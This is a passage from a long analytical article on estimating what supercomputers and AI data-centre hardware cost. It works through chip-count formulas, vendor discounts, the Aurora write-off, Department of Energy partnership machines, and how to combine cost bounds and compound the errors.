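The network's share may be smaller in newer machines. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the typical costs of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $12 billion to $20 billion for computing hardware and $1 billion to $2 billion for networking, so the network is only 8% or 9% of the two combined. Using that share would reduce the factor to about 1.09 and the whole estimate by about 11%. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, because newer systems have more of the network inside the rack, where it counts as computing hardware.

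The price per chip matters more than either factor. Pilz and colleagues used the latest price they could find from before the machine started operating. Most suppliers do not publish wholesale prices, so the figures come from retailers and experts' reports, which can differ widely. For example, the table published by Epoch AI, the research group that hosts the dataset, lists clusters of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for Imbue, Tesla and Poolside. Their estimated costs are $330 million, $360 million and $470 million, respectively.

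Estimates of what the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost differ for similar reasons. Cottier and colleagues put the figure at $800 million, while Epoch AI's table lists $560 million. The 15% discount, which Pilz and colleagues added to the original method, accounts for about half of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because Cottier and colleagues used the earliest available server price instead of the latest chip price.

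### Counting the chips

The simplest way to count chips is to multiply the number of nodes by the number of GPUs in each. Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, had 4,608 nodes with six GPUs each, or 27,648 GPUs in total. When Frontier opened in 2022, it had 9,408 nodes with four GPUs each, or 37,632 in total.

Sources can count the same GPUs differently. Frontier's GPU, the AMD MI250X, consists of two smaller chips in one package, and the operating system treats them as separate GPUs. Oak Ridge therefore describes a node as having eight GPUs, while AMD counts four. An analyst who multiplied Oak Ridge's number by the price of a whole MI250X would double the estimated cost.

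The number of chips can also change after a machine opens. Frontier has grown from 74 cabinets to 77 and now has 9,856 nodes with 39,424 GPUs, 5% more than in 2022. An analyst should therefore match the number of chips to the date of the price.

If the owner has not published the number of nodes, the TOP500 list can help. It gives the number of processor cores, the small units that do the calculations, but usually not the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues estimated the number of chips by dividing the number of cores in a machine's AI chips by the number in each chip, and checked the method on machines whose chip counts they already knew.

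HPC6, a machine owned by the Italian energy company Eni, is a good test because its nodes have the same design as Frontier's. TOP500's *HPC6* gives a total of 3,143,520 cores. Each node has one conventional processor with 64 cores and four MI250X GPUs. According to TechPowerUp, each of the two smaller chips in an MI250X has 110 compute units, which TOP500 counts as cores, so the whole GPU has 220. The calculation is then:

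Cores per node = 64 + 4 × 220 = 944

Nodes = 3,143,520 ÷ 944 = 3,330

GPUs = 3,330 × 4 = 13,320

The division leaves no remainder, which suggests that the assumed node design is right. But insideHPC's *Italian Energy Company Eni Acquiring 600 PFLOPS AMD-Powered HPE-Cray EX HPC System* (2024) reported 3,472 nodes and 13,888 GPUs, so the estimate is 4% too low. Eni probably ran the LINPACK test on only part of the machine, so it is better to treat core counts from the list as a slight underestimate of the chips the owner bought.

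Vague announcements cause larger errors. For ABCI-Q, a Japanese government machine, the source gives only "more than 2,000" GPUs. Epoch AI's table uses 2,048, while a note in the same entry gives an estimate of 2,200. Even this 7% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about prices.

### Frontier: $600 million or $200 million

Frontier is another test of this method, because its chip count is public. Its contract of more than $600 million covered much more than the hardware. Cray, the vendor, said it included development funding, several early systems, a support centre, the main machine and several years of support.

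Epoch AI wrote that Frontier was the most expensive cluster in June 2022, "with a reported cost of $200M", but the table below that sentence lists Frontier's reported cost as $600 million, supported by the quotation "$600M". The table also lists a cost of $970 million calculated from the formula.

The same table lists the $200 million as the reported cost of Summit. The entry quotes a 2017 article from The Next Platform, which estimated that "Sierra represented $125 million of the $325 million of the CORAL procurement". CORAL was the joint purchase that included Summit and Sierra, so subtracting Sierra's share leaves $200 million for Summit. Someone probably confused the two Oak Ridge machines when writing the summary.

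The summary would be inconsistent even without the entry for Frontier. The table puts the GPT-4 cluster, which began operating in April 2022, at $560 million, so the most expensive machine two months later could not have cost only $200 million, though $600 million is possible. Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated and renamed it "GPU clusters", so the sentence may never be corrected.

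The price per chip is an independent check. Working backwards from each total gives the list price at which the formula would produce it:

| | At $600 million | At $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machine, per GPU | $15,900 | $5,300 |
| List price implied by the formula | $9,300 | $3,100 |
| Price after the formula's 15% discount | $7,900 | $2,600 |
| Total discount from a list price of $14,500 | 46% | 82% |

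The $14,500 in the last row is the list price behind Epoch AI's calculation. Dividing $970 million by 37,632 chips and by 1.71 gives about $15,000 in 2025 dollars, or $14,500 at 2022 prices. This is plausible, since the same calculation gives about $13,000 for the NVIDIA A100s in the GPT-4 cluster, and a press report that Pilz and colleagues cite put AMD's next chip, the MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000.

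At $600 million, Oak Ridge would have paid a little over half the list price, which is in line with what laboratories reportedly pay, while at $200 million it would have paid less than a fifth. The reconstruction from Oak Ridge's budget, which gave roughly $620 million to $720 million, also supports the higher figure. This leaves $600 million as the contract value, and the $200 million figure is for Summit.

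However, the $600 million also includes engineering and support. At the illustrative rates used earlier for Discovery (10% of the total for engineering, and 5% of the hardware price per year for five years of support), the hardware would have cost $432 million. The implied list price then falls to $6,700 and the total discount rises to 61%. These rates are guesses, but subtracting any amount for engineering and support makes the discount larger.

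### What laboratories pay

The 15% discount is the least certain of the three factors. Pilz and colleagues chose it because it gave the best match between their estimates and published costs, and because it was close to a figure derived from the work of analysts at the bank Citi. The analysts' numbers implied that Microsoft paid 33% less for AI chips than other buyers. If Microsoft and the others bought equal numbers of chips and the others paid full price, the average discount would be about 16%.

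US national laboratories seem to get discounts much larger than 15%. Pilz and colleagues cite reporting by The Next Platform which implies that Oak Ridge got close to 50% off Summit's GPUs. They also cite its claim that companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as the laboratories. If companies get 15% off the list price, the laboratories' discount would be 43% to 58%. Pilz and colleagues accept that their flat 15% discount probably overestimates costs for these laboratories and for the largest commercial buyers.

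Timing may explain part of the laboratories' discount. Oak Ridge signed the contract for Frontier in 2019, more than two years before AMD launched the MI250X. The laboratory committed to tens of thousands of chips before they had a list price, when AMD had few large customers for this type of chip. A company that ordered the same GPU in 2022 had less to offer AMD.

The next table compares the formula's estimates with published costs for eight machines in Epoch AI's table. Amounts are in millions of 2025 dollars, and the last column gives the discount that would make the formula match the published cost.

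| Machine | Published cost | Formula | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 220 | 600 | 69% |
| Aurora | 500 | 940 | 55% |
| LUMI | 170 | 310 | 53% |
| Frontier | 620 | 970 | 46% |
| Perlmutter | 150 | 200 | 36% |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 280 | 310 | 23% |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 160 | 150 | 9% |
| Gefion (Denmark) | 99 | 58 | none |

The matching discount for the seven public machines together (all except Gefion) is 49%. A flat 15% is clearly too low for this group, though the group is only part of the dataset and includes several of the world's largest customers.

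Gefion is the exception because a private foundation owns most of it. Its published cost is 71% higher than the formula's result. That cost is the sum of contributions from the foundation and a Danish state investment fund, so it may include running costs or a building, as announced totals often do.

Fitting a discount to published costs is difficult mainly because the costs are biased in different directions. Most come from public buyers, who tend to get better prices than companies, so the fitted discount may be too high for a commercial machine. But many also include support or engineering, which makes the hardware look more expensive and the discount smaller. Some are planned budgets. These biases partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

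The fitted discount also includes any errors in the other factors. If the true server factor for a laboratory's machine were 1.4 instead of 1.64, the formula's result before any discount would be 17% too high, and an analyst who compared it with the published cost would mistake this error for a discount. A factor of 1.4 is plausible because the 1.64 comes from NVIDIA's own complete servers, whose price includes the company's markup, while Frontier's nodes are a Cray design.

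A larger discount on the GPUs cannot fully explain why Summit's published cost is lower than the formula's result. Raising the assumed discount from 15% to 50% reduces the result from $600 million to $353 million, which is still 60% more than the published cost. Either the formula's other factors are too high for Summit or the published cost is too low.

The published cost is itself weak evidence. The Next Platform divided the $325 million between Summit and Sierra by assuming that both cost the same per unit of speed. Since both machines use the V100, this amounts to dividing the money by the number of GPUs, which gives about $7,230 per GPU for each machine. The two costs are therefore only one piece of evidence about laboratory prices. GAO's figure for Sierra was $171 million, 37% more than The Next Platform's estimate of $125 million. If the estimate for Summit was too low by the same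 proportion, Summit cost about $274 million, which is considerably closer to the formula's result.

For a large machine at a US national laboratory, a discount of about half is probably a better starting point than 15%. The three factors then multiply to about 1.0, so the hardware costs roughly as much as its AI chips would at list price. For Frontier, 37,632 chips at $14,500 come to $546 million. This is a plausible hardware cost under a $600 million contract, but it doesn't independently confirm the rule, because the larger discount is based partly on Frontier. Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost of a machine to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases, and a more accurate discount removes only part of that uncertainty.

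### Chips without a usable price

The formula works best for GPUs that a vendor sells separately to many customers. Some government machines use packages that combine a GPU with a conventional processor. The server factor is meant to cover that processor, so applying it to the package's price counts the processor twice.

Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer, has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 packages. The formula gives a cost of $490 million, four times the reported cost of about $120 million. Removing the server factor lowers the estimate to $299 million, which is still two and a half times the reported cost even though it leaves out the circuit boards, power supplies and cooling that the packages need. The package price used in the formula must therefore also be too high, unless the reported cost covers only part of the machine.

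El Capitan has the same problem with AMD's MI300A. The chip had almost no open market because Livermore was taking nearly all that AMD could make, The Next Platform wrote in early 2024. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that El Dorado, a Sandia machine with 1,520 of these chips, cost $62 million, or about $40,800 per chip. At that rate, El Capitan, which has more than 44,000 of them, would cost about $1.8 billion, three times its budget. El Dorado is probably the Sandia test system for which NNSA budgeted $16.4 million. If that was the full price, Epoch AI's estimate is nearly four times too high.

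NVIDIA sells its newer systems by the rack, which requires a different calculation. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors, at $3 million, or about $41,700 per GPU. This price already includes the servers, so an analyst should leave out the 1.64 factor and apply only the network factor and the discount, which gives about $43,600 per GPU. The whole formula would give $71,400. Even $43,600 may be slightly too high, since the rack price includes some of the network.

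Custom chips may have no price. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them, so Pilz and colleagues estimated their prices from NVIDIA chips with similar specifications and manufacturing costs. The results can look odd. In Epoch AI's table, a machine with TPU v4 chips costs about $8,900 per chip, while one with the newer v5p costs about $6,500, even though the v5p is about 1.7 times as fast at 16-bit precision. Google may have cut its costs that much, but there is no sale price to check the estimates against.

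Governments seldom buy TPUs, but some have paid for their own processors. Japan did this for Fugaku, which has no GPUs. China's Sunway OceanLight uses domestic processors that work mainly as conventional processors, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count them as AI chips. The formula fits neither machine because its factors are for servers built around GPUs. For Fugaku, the science ministry's total of ¥130 billion is a better starting point than a chip count.

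A chip count can also leave out expensive parts of a machine. Epoch AI's estimate of $120 million for Venado, at Los Alamos, counts its 2,560 GH200 packages but not the 920 packages that contain only conventional processors. The French machine Jean Zay has three generations of NVIDIA GPU, including 1,832 V100s left over from an earlier configuration, but the table has columns for only two types of chip. For a machine that grew in stages, it is safer to estimate each purchase separately, using prices from the year of that purchase.

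## When the government does not pay the full price

An analyst can use a chip count to estimate what a machine's hardware would cost on ordinary commercial terms. Governments sometimes get much better terms because the vendor takes a loss, keeps ownership or uses part of the machine itself. In those cases, the analyst has to distinguish between the public payment, the price the vendor charges, and the production cost, which is what the vendor and its suppliers spend to make the machine.

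In an ordinary purchase, the government pays the vendor's full price, which covers the production cost and the vendor's profit. If the vendor sells at a loss, the price is below the production cost. If a company pays for part of the machine in return for computing time, the government pays less than the full price. If the vendor keeps the machine, there may be no sale price, and the government may instead pay a fee for access or offer space and power.

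### Aurora and Intel's loss

Argonne's Aurora is the clearest case of a vendor taking a loss. In 2015 the Department of Energy announced a $200 million contract with Intel for a machine with a peak of 180 petaFLOP/s, due by the end of 2018. It was to have more than 50,000 nodes, each with a single Intel Knights Hill processor, according to The Next Platform's *First Look At Oak Ridge's "Frontier" Exascaler, Contrasted To Argonne's "Aurora"*. Intel cancelled that processor and proposed a different machine, with two conventional processors and six GPUs in each node. In March 2019 the Department announced a new contract worth more than $500 million, with delivery in 2021. Delays to Intel's new chips then pushed the date back again.

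In July 2021 Intel warned investors of a one-time charge related to its federal business, which it would record in the fourth quarter. A charge is a cost or loss that a company records in its accounts, whether or not it pays cash at the time. The Next Platform took the charge to be about $300 million, subtracted it from Aurora's $500 million budget and concluded that Argonne was getting the machine for about $200 million. It hedged this with "if that is indeed what that writeoff is".

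The charge almost certainly relates to Aurora, although Intel did not name the machine. Intel's finance chief, George Davis, told analysts that the charge concerned high-performance computing at Intel Federal, the subsidiary that held the Aurora contract. His answer is in Statementdog's bilingual transcript, *英特爾 (INTC) 2021 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. An analyst gave the $300 million figure, and Davis neither confirmed nor disputed it.

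Intel later reported a more precise figure of $333 million in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, as a 2021 charge on a federal contract that had generated $71 million of revenue. It is unclear whether Intel had already deducted that revenue from the charge. If not, the net loss was $262 million.

Intel's profit forecast gives a similar estimate of the charge. According to MarketBeat's *Intel Q3 2021 Earnings Call Transcript*, Intel expected fourth-quarter revenue of $18.3 billion and a gross margin of about 53.5%, or about 55% without the charge. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, so the charge was about 1.5% of $18.3 billion, or $275 million. The table repeats The Next Platform's subtraction using each estimate of the charge, in millions of dollars.

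| Basis for the loss | Loss | $500 million minus the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reported charge minus revenue | 262 | 238 |
| Effect on forecast gross margin | 275 | 225 |
| Analyst's figure in July 2021 | 300 | 200 |
| Reported charge | 333 | 167 |

The arithmetic is therefore about right. The weak point is the assumption that Intel's loss was the government's gain.

### A price cut or a cost overrun

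Intel could have lost $333 million without cutting the price at all. Under US accounting rules, a company that expects to lose money on a long-term contract generally has to record the whole expected loss at once. If Aurora's price was still $500 million but Intel now expected to spend $833 million on it, the charge would have been the same. The two explanations give very different results, in millions of dollars:

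| | Price cut | Cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Public payment | 167 | 500 |
| Intel's loss | 333 | 333 |
| Production cost | 500 | 833 |

In each column, the production cost is the public payment plus Intel's loss. A mixture of the two cases is also possible, with a public payment between $167 million and $500 million.

The trade press favoured the first explanation. AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings* says the charge appears to be for penalty payments to the government, "in essence, a partial refund". Davis's remarks are consistent with this. He said Intel would record the charge when it executed a contract, and a new or amended contract could have lowered the price. But it could also have committed Intel to delivering more expensive hardware for the old price.

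The accounts slightly favour an overrun over a refund. A company normally records a refund to a customer as a reduction in revenue, but Intel reported the charge separately from the contract's revenue. Lease payments on Aurora also helped raise Argonne's budget in fiscal year 2024, so the government was still paying for hardware well after the charge. The machine was therefore not free, but it may have been discounted, since the Department did not publish the amount.

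The $200 million is therefore a guess about the public payment, so it should not go into a dataset as Aurora's reported cost. Analysts should also check which Aurora the figure refers to, because it matches the value of the 2015 contract for the machine that Intel never built.

### Which amount to use for Aurora

A forecaster estimating how much computation a dollar buys needs the production cost, or the price a vendor could charge without losing money. For Aurora, that is at least $500 million under either explanation if the charge was $333 million. The formula based on chip counts gives a similar result. Epoch AI's estimate of $940 million includes a 15% discount, so the formula gives about $1,106 million at list prices. The 50% discount that seems typical for US laboratories would reduce that to about $550 million, although Intel's GPU had so few other buyers that its list price is a weak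 guide.

The unit price depends heavily on which cost figure is used. In January 2022 Intel described Aurora as a 2-exaFLOP/s machine. At $500 million, that is $250 per teraFLOP/s, fairly close to the $214 for El Capitan. At $200 million it is $100, and a forecaster who used that figure would mistake Intel's loss for technical progress. At $833 million it is about $417, but some of that cost may reflect Intel's manufacturing problems, which another vendor would not have had.

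An account of public spending should record what the government paid, including lease interest. Without the payment records, $500 million is a reasonable upper estimate of what the contract cost the public, and any discount should be listed separately and marked as uncertain.

A low purchase price can also come with higher running costs. Before delivery, The Next Platform expected Aurora to draw up to 60 megawatts, compared with 29 for Frontier. At those levels, four years of electricity would cost about $124 million more for Aurora at The Next Platform's assumed price of $1 per watt per year, or about $76 million more at $70 per megawatt-hour. That would offset roughly 25% to 40% of a $300 million discount.

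### Who owns the new partnership machines

In the partnerships that the Department of Energy announced in October 2025, companies agreed in advance to bear part of the cost, whereas Intel presumably did not plan to lose money on Aurora. The machines are Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, built with AMD and HPE, and Solstice and Equinox at Argonne, built with NVIDIA and Oracle. A Department official said that the companies would provide the Oak Ridge machines and the capital, the Department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power.

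That description suits Lux better than Discovery. Lux is a cluster for training and running AI models. AMD leads the project, HPE supplies the servers and Oracle provides cloud infrastructure, according to Technology Magazine's *AMD and HPE Power DOE's $1bn AI Supercomputer Push*. But Discovery came out of Oak Ridge's ordinary tender, and the laboratory later asked lenders to finance it. The Department also kept Discovery's project, OLCF-6, in its science computing budget.

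| Machine | Host | Owner | Users | Public money on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Probably a company | The Department and its partners | Part of a $1.2 billion request |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Probably a lender until the lease ends | Mainly public researchers | $500 million estimated price, of which a lease may cover most |
| Solstice | Argonne | Probably a company | The Department and its partners | Part of the same request |
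| Equinox | Argonne | Unclear | Public researchers; company share unclear | Part of the same request |

We inferred the owners in the table from how the partners described the deals, and the contracts could differ. Ownership matters because a company that owns a machine can take it back, upgrade it or sell time on it, and the government would then have bought only a few years of service. The unit price depends even more on each partner's share of the computing time, which the announcements did not give.

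AMD put the total investment in Lux and Discovery at about $1 billion of public and private money. Technology Magazine described the same sum as an investment by the Department, which would mean it was all public money. An analyst who used that description would overstate the public payment by whatever the companies contributed.

Subtracting Discovery's estimated price of $500 million from the $1 billion gives only a rough figure of $500 million for Lux. The Discovery estimate dates from July 2024, more than a year before the partnership, and may exclude development work. If Discovery's share is $600 million, Lux's share falls to $400 million. Neither figure for Lux would show how much of it the public paid for.

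### A separate office with its own budget

Public money for the other three machines falls under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for the office, which received no appropriation for fiscal year 2026. The Department requested less, $1.1 billion, for its whole science computing programme, so an analyst who read only the computing centres' budget lines would miss most of the proposed spending.

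The justification refers only to "multiple AI supercomputers" at Argonne and Oak Ridge. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) identifies them as Lux, Equinox and Solstice. The Department did not divide the money among them, and its table of spending by site assigns the full $1.2 billion to Washington headquarters.

The $1.2 billion request also covers more than buying supercomputers. In one passage, the Department lists buying them among the request's purposes, along with equipment and infrastructure upgrades. In its explanation of the budget change, it mentions operating the new machines and improving infrastructure, but not buying the machines. The office also plans to explore prize competitions for quantum computers. The hardware could therefore account for most of the $1.2 billion or very little of it.

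Some public costs will appear in other budget lines. The Department of Energy wrote in its science computing request that the existing computing centres were helping the new office deploy and manage its machines. If the centres do not charge the office for that work, the cost stays in the centres' budget.

Accounts also differ on where the $1.2 billion would come from. Zhang reported that the Department wanted to reuse money Congress had already appropriated for hydrogen projects, and that the sum was therefore outside the Department's headline budget. But according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the request reallocated $1.2 billion from the Office of Science.

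Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a copy of the committee's text, gives $8.38 billion for all programmes under the Under Secretary for Science. That includes $7.14 billion for the Office of Science and about $40 million for three small offices, which leaves $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office. An analyst who adds the AI and quantum office's request to the $8.38 billion would therefore count it twice. If Zhang is right, an analyst who relies on the headline budget might leave the request out altogether.

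As of June 2026, the House of Representatives' spending bill included no money for the office. It gave the science computing programme $71 million more than the Department had requested, far too little to replace the $1.2 billion. A House bill is not a final appropriation, but this one shows why an analyst should not count the request as money spent on the machines.

The machines' schedules did not depend entirely on that money. The laboratories had announced that Lux and Equinox would be deployed in 2026, before or just after the start of the fiscal year covered by the request. Either the companies were paying first, or the laboratories had other funds.

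### When the vendor keeps half the computing time

Sharing a machine affects the unit price. Suppose, for example, that a machine has a peak of 2 exaFLOP/s and costs $400 million, all of it for hardware. The government pays $150 million, the vendor pays the other $250 million, and each gets half the computing time.

| Calculation | Amount ($ million) | Performance (exaFLOP/s) | Cost per teraFLOP/s |
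|---|---|---|---|
| Public payment ÷ whole machine | 150 | 2 | $75 |
| Public payment ÷ public half | 150 | 1 | $150 |
| Full cost ÷ whole machine | 400 | 2 | $200 |

The $75 figure is wrong for any purpose, because it divides part of the cost by all of the performance. The $150 figure is what the government pays for the computing power it can use, so it suits a public account. A forecaster needs the $200 figure. If the previous machine also cost $200 per teraFLOP/s, using $75 would suggest that prices had fallen by more than 60% when they had not changed.

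Dividing by the public share gives the full unit cost only if each side pays in proportion to its computing time. On that basis, the government would pay $200 million here, but it pays $150 million, perhaps because it contributes something other than cash.

The government is likely to contribute electricity. If the laboratory hosts the machine and pays for a constant 20 megawatts at $70 per megawatt-hour, the bill is about $61 million over five years. Half of that, about $31 million, pays for electricity for the vendor's share. Adding it to the cash payment brings the public cost to $181 million, or $181 per teraFLOP/s of public computing power. This removes most of the apparent discount, even without counting the building and the staff.

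The gap between the public payment and the full cost could be much larger for Solstice and Equinox. NVIDIA announced 100,000 of its Blackwell GPUs for Solstice and 10,000 for Equinox. At the $43,600 per GPU derived earlier from the price of a GB200 rack, the hardware would cost about $4.4 billion for Solstice and $0.4 billion for Equinox, or $4.8 billion in total. The $1.2 billion request is a quarter of that, and it also has to cover Lux and the office's other work.

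Even if the estimate is three times too high, the two machines would cost $1.6 billion, still more than the request. The Department could ask for more in later years, but on these figures companies would have to pay for most of the hardware. Dividing the request by the 110,000 GPUs gives about $10,900 each, which is the public money requested per GPU and does not show what the GPUs cost.

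## Combining bounds and judging the error

An analyst usually ends up with several conflicting cost figures for one machine, some of which are limits and others estimates. A contract ceiling of $500 million is compatible with a price of $300 million, whereas a chip-count estimate of $500 million means the cost was probably close to that amount, above or below. It is better to rule out impossible costs with the limits first, then use the estimates to choose among the remaining costs, than to average all the figures.

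### Upper and lower bounds

| Evidence | Bound on the cost | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum price in a tender | Upper | The cap is binding and the buyer adds nothing later |
| Contract ceiling | Upper | It covers every contract for the machine, and no amendment raises it |
| Sum of a facility's budgets | Upper | It includes every payment year, and nobody else pays |
| Recorded payments | Lower | They were all for this machine, and the vendor refunds nothing |
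| "More than" in an announcement | Lower | The figure covers only the parts the analyst wants |
| Chip count | Neither | |

A ceiling that covers hardware plus other items, such as maintenance, is still an upper bound on the hardware cost, though a looser one, but a payment that covers the same items is not a lower bound on the hardware cost.

The top of an announced price range is the least reliable upper bound. Frontier's contract and El Capitan's combined ceilings both exceeded the maximum that the Department of Energy announced in 2018.

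Later changes can make even a firmer bound wrong. GAO lists two weapons laboratory machines that became much faster after they opened. Red Storm went from 41 to 284 teraFLOP/s, and Blue Gene/L went from 367 to 596. The original contract's ceiling may not cover such an upgrade. One agency's budget also doesn't limit what a second agency pays, such as the Office of Science in El Capitan's case. If the vendor contributes money or takes a loss, as Intel did on Aurora, a bound on the public payment doesn't limit the production cost.

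Lower bounds based on payments are safer but often too low to be useful. By August 2020, payments to El Capitan's vendor came to only 2% of the machine's budget. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) suggests subtracting the chip maker's profit margin from the retail price instead. If we assume the margin is 70% of the price, a $20,000 chip costs $6,000 to make, and the vendor is unlikely to sell it for less, although this sometimes happens, as it did with Aurora.

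### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory buys a machine with 12,000 GPUs. An analyst wants to estimate its acquisition cost, including engineering and five years of support but excluding site work. The ceiling and the payments cover exactly those parts. All figures are invented. They are in millions of dollars, except for the list price per GPU.

| Evidence | Figure | Implication |
|---|---|---|
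| Tender range | 250 to 450 | At most 450, if the top is a firm cap |
| Contract ceiling | 360 | At most 360 |
| Facility budget, years 1 to 5 | 150, 170, 200, 210, 190 | At most 920 |
| Payments by year 4 | 180 | At least 180 |
| 12,000 GPUs at a list price of $20,000 | 240 | An estimate, not a bound |

The cost has to satisfy every bound, so the analyst takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, which gives a range of $180 million to $360 million. The $250 million at the bottom of the tender range is not a lower bound, because a vendor can bid less.

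The budget also provides an estimate. If the facility would have spent $110 million to $130 million a year without the new machine, subtracting five years of that spending from $920 million leaves $270 million to $370 million, with a midpoint of $320 million. This estimate is slightly too high because it includes site work.

For the chip count, the analyst assumes the 50% discount that seems typical for US national laboratories. The server, network and discount factors then multiply to about 1.0, and the hardware costs $242 million. Five years of support at 5% a year bring that to $303 million. If engineering is 10% of the total, the total is $303 million ÷ 0.9, or $336 million.

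With a 15% discount, the same steps would give about $570 million, which is above the ceiling. The ceiling therefore implies that the laboratory received a discount of at least 46%, if the other assumptions are right. A bound can narrow the range of an uncertain assumption as well as limit the answer.

The two estimates, $320 million and $336 million, are close, so the analyst could reasonably report a cost of about $330 million including engineering and five years of support, probably between $270 million and $360 million. The lower end comes from the budget estimate, because a cost near $180 million would mean the laboratory had almost finished paying by year 4.

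The central value need not be the midpoint of the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of each building at Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas that OpenAI uses. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers chose 147 instead of the midpoint, about 165, because they found 147 the most trustworthy and consistent value.

New evidence can move the range. If a second agency turned out to have paid $40 million for development under a separate subcontract, the upper bound would rise to $400 million and the budget estimate to $360 million. The chip-count estimate would stay the same, since it already includes an allowance for engineering.

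Sometimes no cost satisfies every bound. If a contract had a ceiling of $360 million but an audit found payments of $380 million, at least one of the conditions in the first table would be false. Perhaps an amendment had raised the ceiling, or some of the payments were for another machine. The analyst should find out which condition is false before giving any range.

### What a threefold error means

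Most machines have too few documents for such a narrow range. For the costs in their 2025 dataset, Pilz and colleagues give a 90% interval of half an order of magnitude in each direction. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is the square root of ten, or about 3.16. For a chip-count estimate of $600 million, the interval is:

$600 million ÷ 3.16 = $190 million

$600 million × 3.16 = $1,900 million

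The top of the interval is ten times the bottom, and the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. Most of the probability is closer to the middle. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is an even chance that the true cost is within a factor of 1.6 of the estimate, or between about $370 million and $960 million.

This threefold interval suits a cost calculated from chips. It would be far too wide for Frontier's $600 million, a contract value whose main uncertainty is what it covers. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the dataset contains both reported and calculated costs, so users should check which kind they have before applying the interval.

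The interval is the researchers' judgement, but it can be roughly checked against the machines discussed earlier. The formula's result was within a factor of 3.16 of the published or budgeted cost for eight of ten machines. It was off by about a factor of four for the other two, Alps and El Dorado, which use combined processor packages. Eight out of ten is compatible with a 90% interval in such a small sample.

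However, the formula was too high for eight of the ten machines, which suggests that it systematically overestimates what public buyers pay. With a 50% discount instead of 15%, the estimates for the seven public machines with ordinary GPUs are all within a factor of about 1.8 of their published costs. For such a machine, a factor of two is probably a fairer margin of error than three, so an estimate of $600 million would have a range of $300 million to $1,200 million. This range may be a little too narrow, because those seven machines are also the main evidence for the 50% discount.

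### How errors combine

The chip-count formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so if the errors are independent, the combined error on the logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the 90% errors are a factor of 2 for the chip price, 1.25 for the server and network overhead, and 1.5 for the discount. Their base-10 logarithms are about 0.30, 0.10 and 0.18.

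Combined error = √(0.30² + 0.10² + 0.18²) = 0.36, which is a factor of 2.3

The price accounts for more than two thirds of the sum of squares, so better information about the overhead would hardly help. An analyst with limited time should look for a more accurate price estimate.

The errors may not be independent. In a chip shortage, list prices rise and discounts shrink, so an analyst who uses figures from before the shortage will underestimate both the list price and the share of it that the buyer pays. If all three errors are in the same direction, they multiply to 2 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 3.75. The combined error is probably between this and the result for independent errors. For cases without data, GAO cites a US government handbook that recommends a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always move together.

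| Relationship between the errors | Combined factor | Range for a $600 million estimate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.3 | 260 to 1,380 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 2.7 | 220 to 1,640 |
| Always move together | 3.75 | 160 to 2,250 |

Correlation widens the range but barely changes the median. In an aircraft example in GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, adding a strong correlation raised the median cost from $2,611 million to $2,612 million and the 80th-percentile cost by $24 million.

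The analyst also has to estimate the error in each input, and people tend to make these estimates too small. GAO reports that experts identify at most 70% of the possible range, and describes a correction that treats their minimum and maximum as the 15th and 85th percentiles. With this correction, an analyst who feels sure of a price to within a factor of 1.5 would use a factor of about 1.9 for a 90% interval.

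Shared errors matter most when a study covers many machines. If 25 estimates each have an independent threefold error, most of the error cancels when they are averaged on a logarithmic scale, and the average is accurate to within a factor of about 1.25. But if every estimate is based on a 15% discount and the true discount was 50%, every estimate is 70% too high, and so is the average, however many machines the study includes.

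Epoch AI's newer work on data centres applies a shared factor of this kind, a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, to every site regardless of its hardware or opening date. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Almost all of the 14% difference probably comes from the change in definition. IT power includes some equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI assumes that it is 1.14 times server power, so the old figure is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Applying the old figure to IT power without converting it would overestimate every site's capital cost by about 16%.

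### The direction of each error

Many errors tend to run in one direction, which a symmetrical interval does not show. When the analyst knows that direction, it is better to correct the estimate than to widen the range.

| Source of error | Usual effect on the estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|
| Early plan taken as the final cost | Too low |
| Ceiling taken as the final cost | Too high |
| Operations or support included in the price | Too high |
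| Outdated chip price | Too high, or too low in a shortage |
| Later upgrade left out | Too low |
| Same overhead factors for every machine | Either; probably too high for laboratories' custom designs |
| Same discount for every buyer | Too high for US national laboratories |
| Wrong inflation index | Either |

The first entry reflects government projects in general. GAO found that independent estimates are usually higher than the project office's and closer to the final cost. Supercomputers may be an exception, because buyers often fix the budget and let the performance vary, as with El Capitan.

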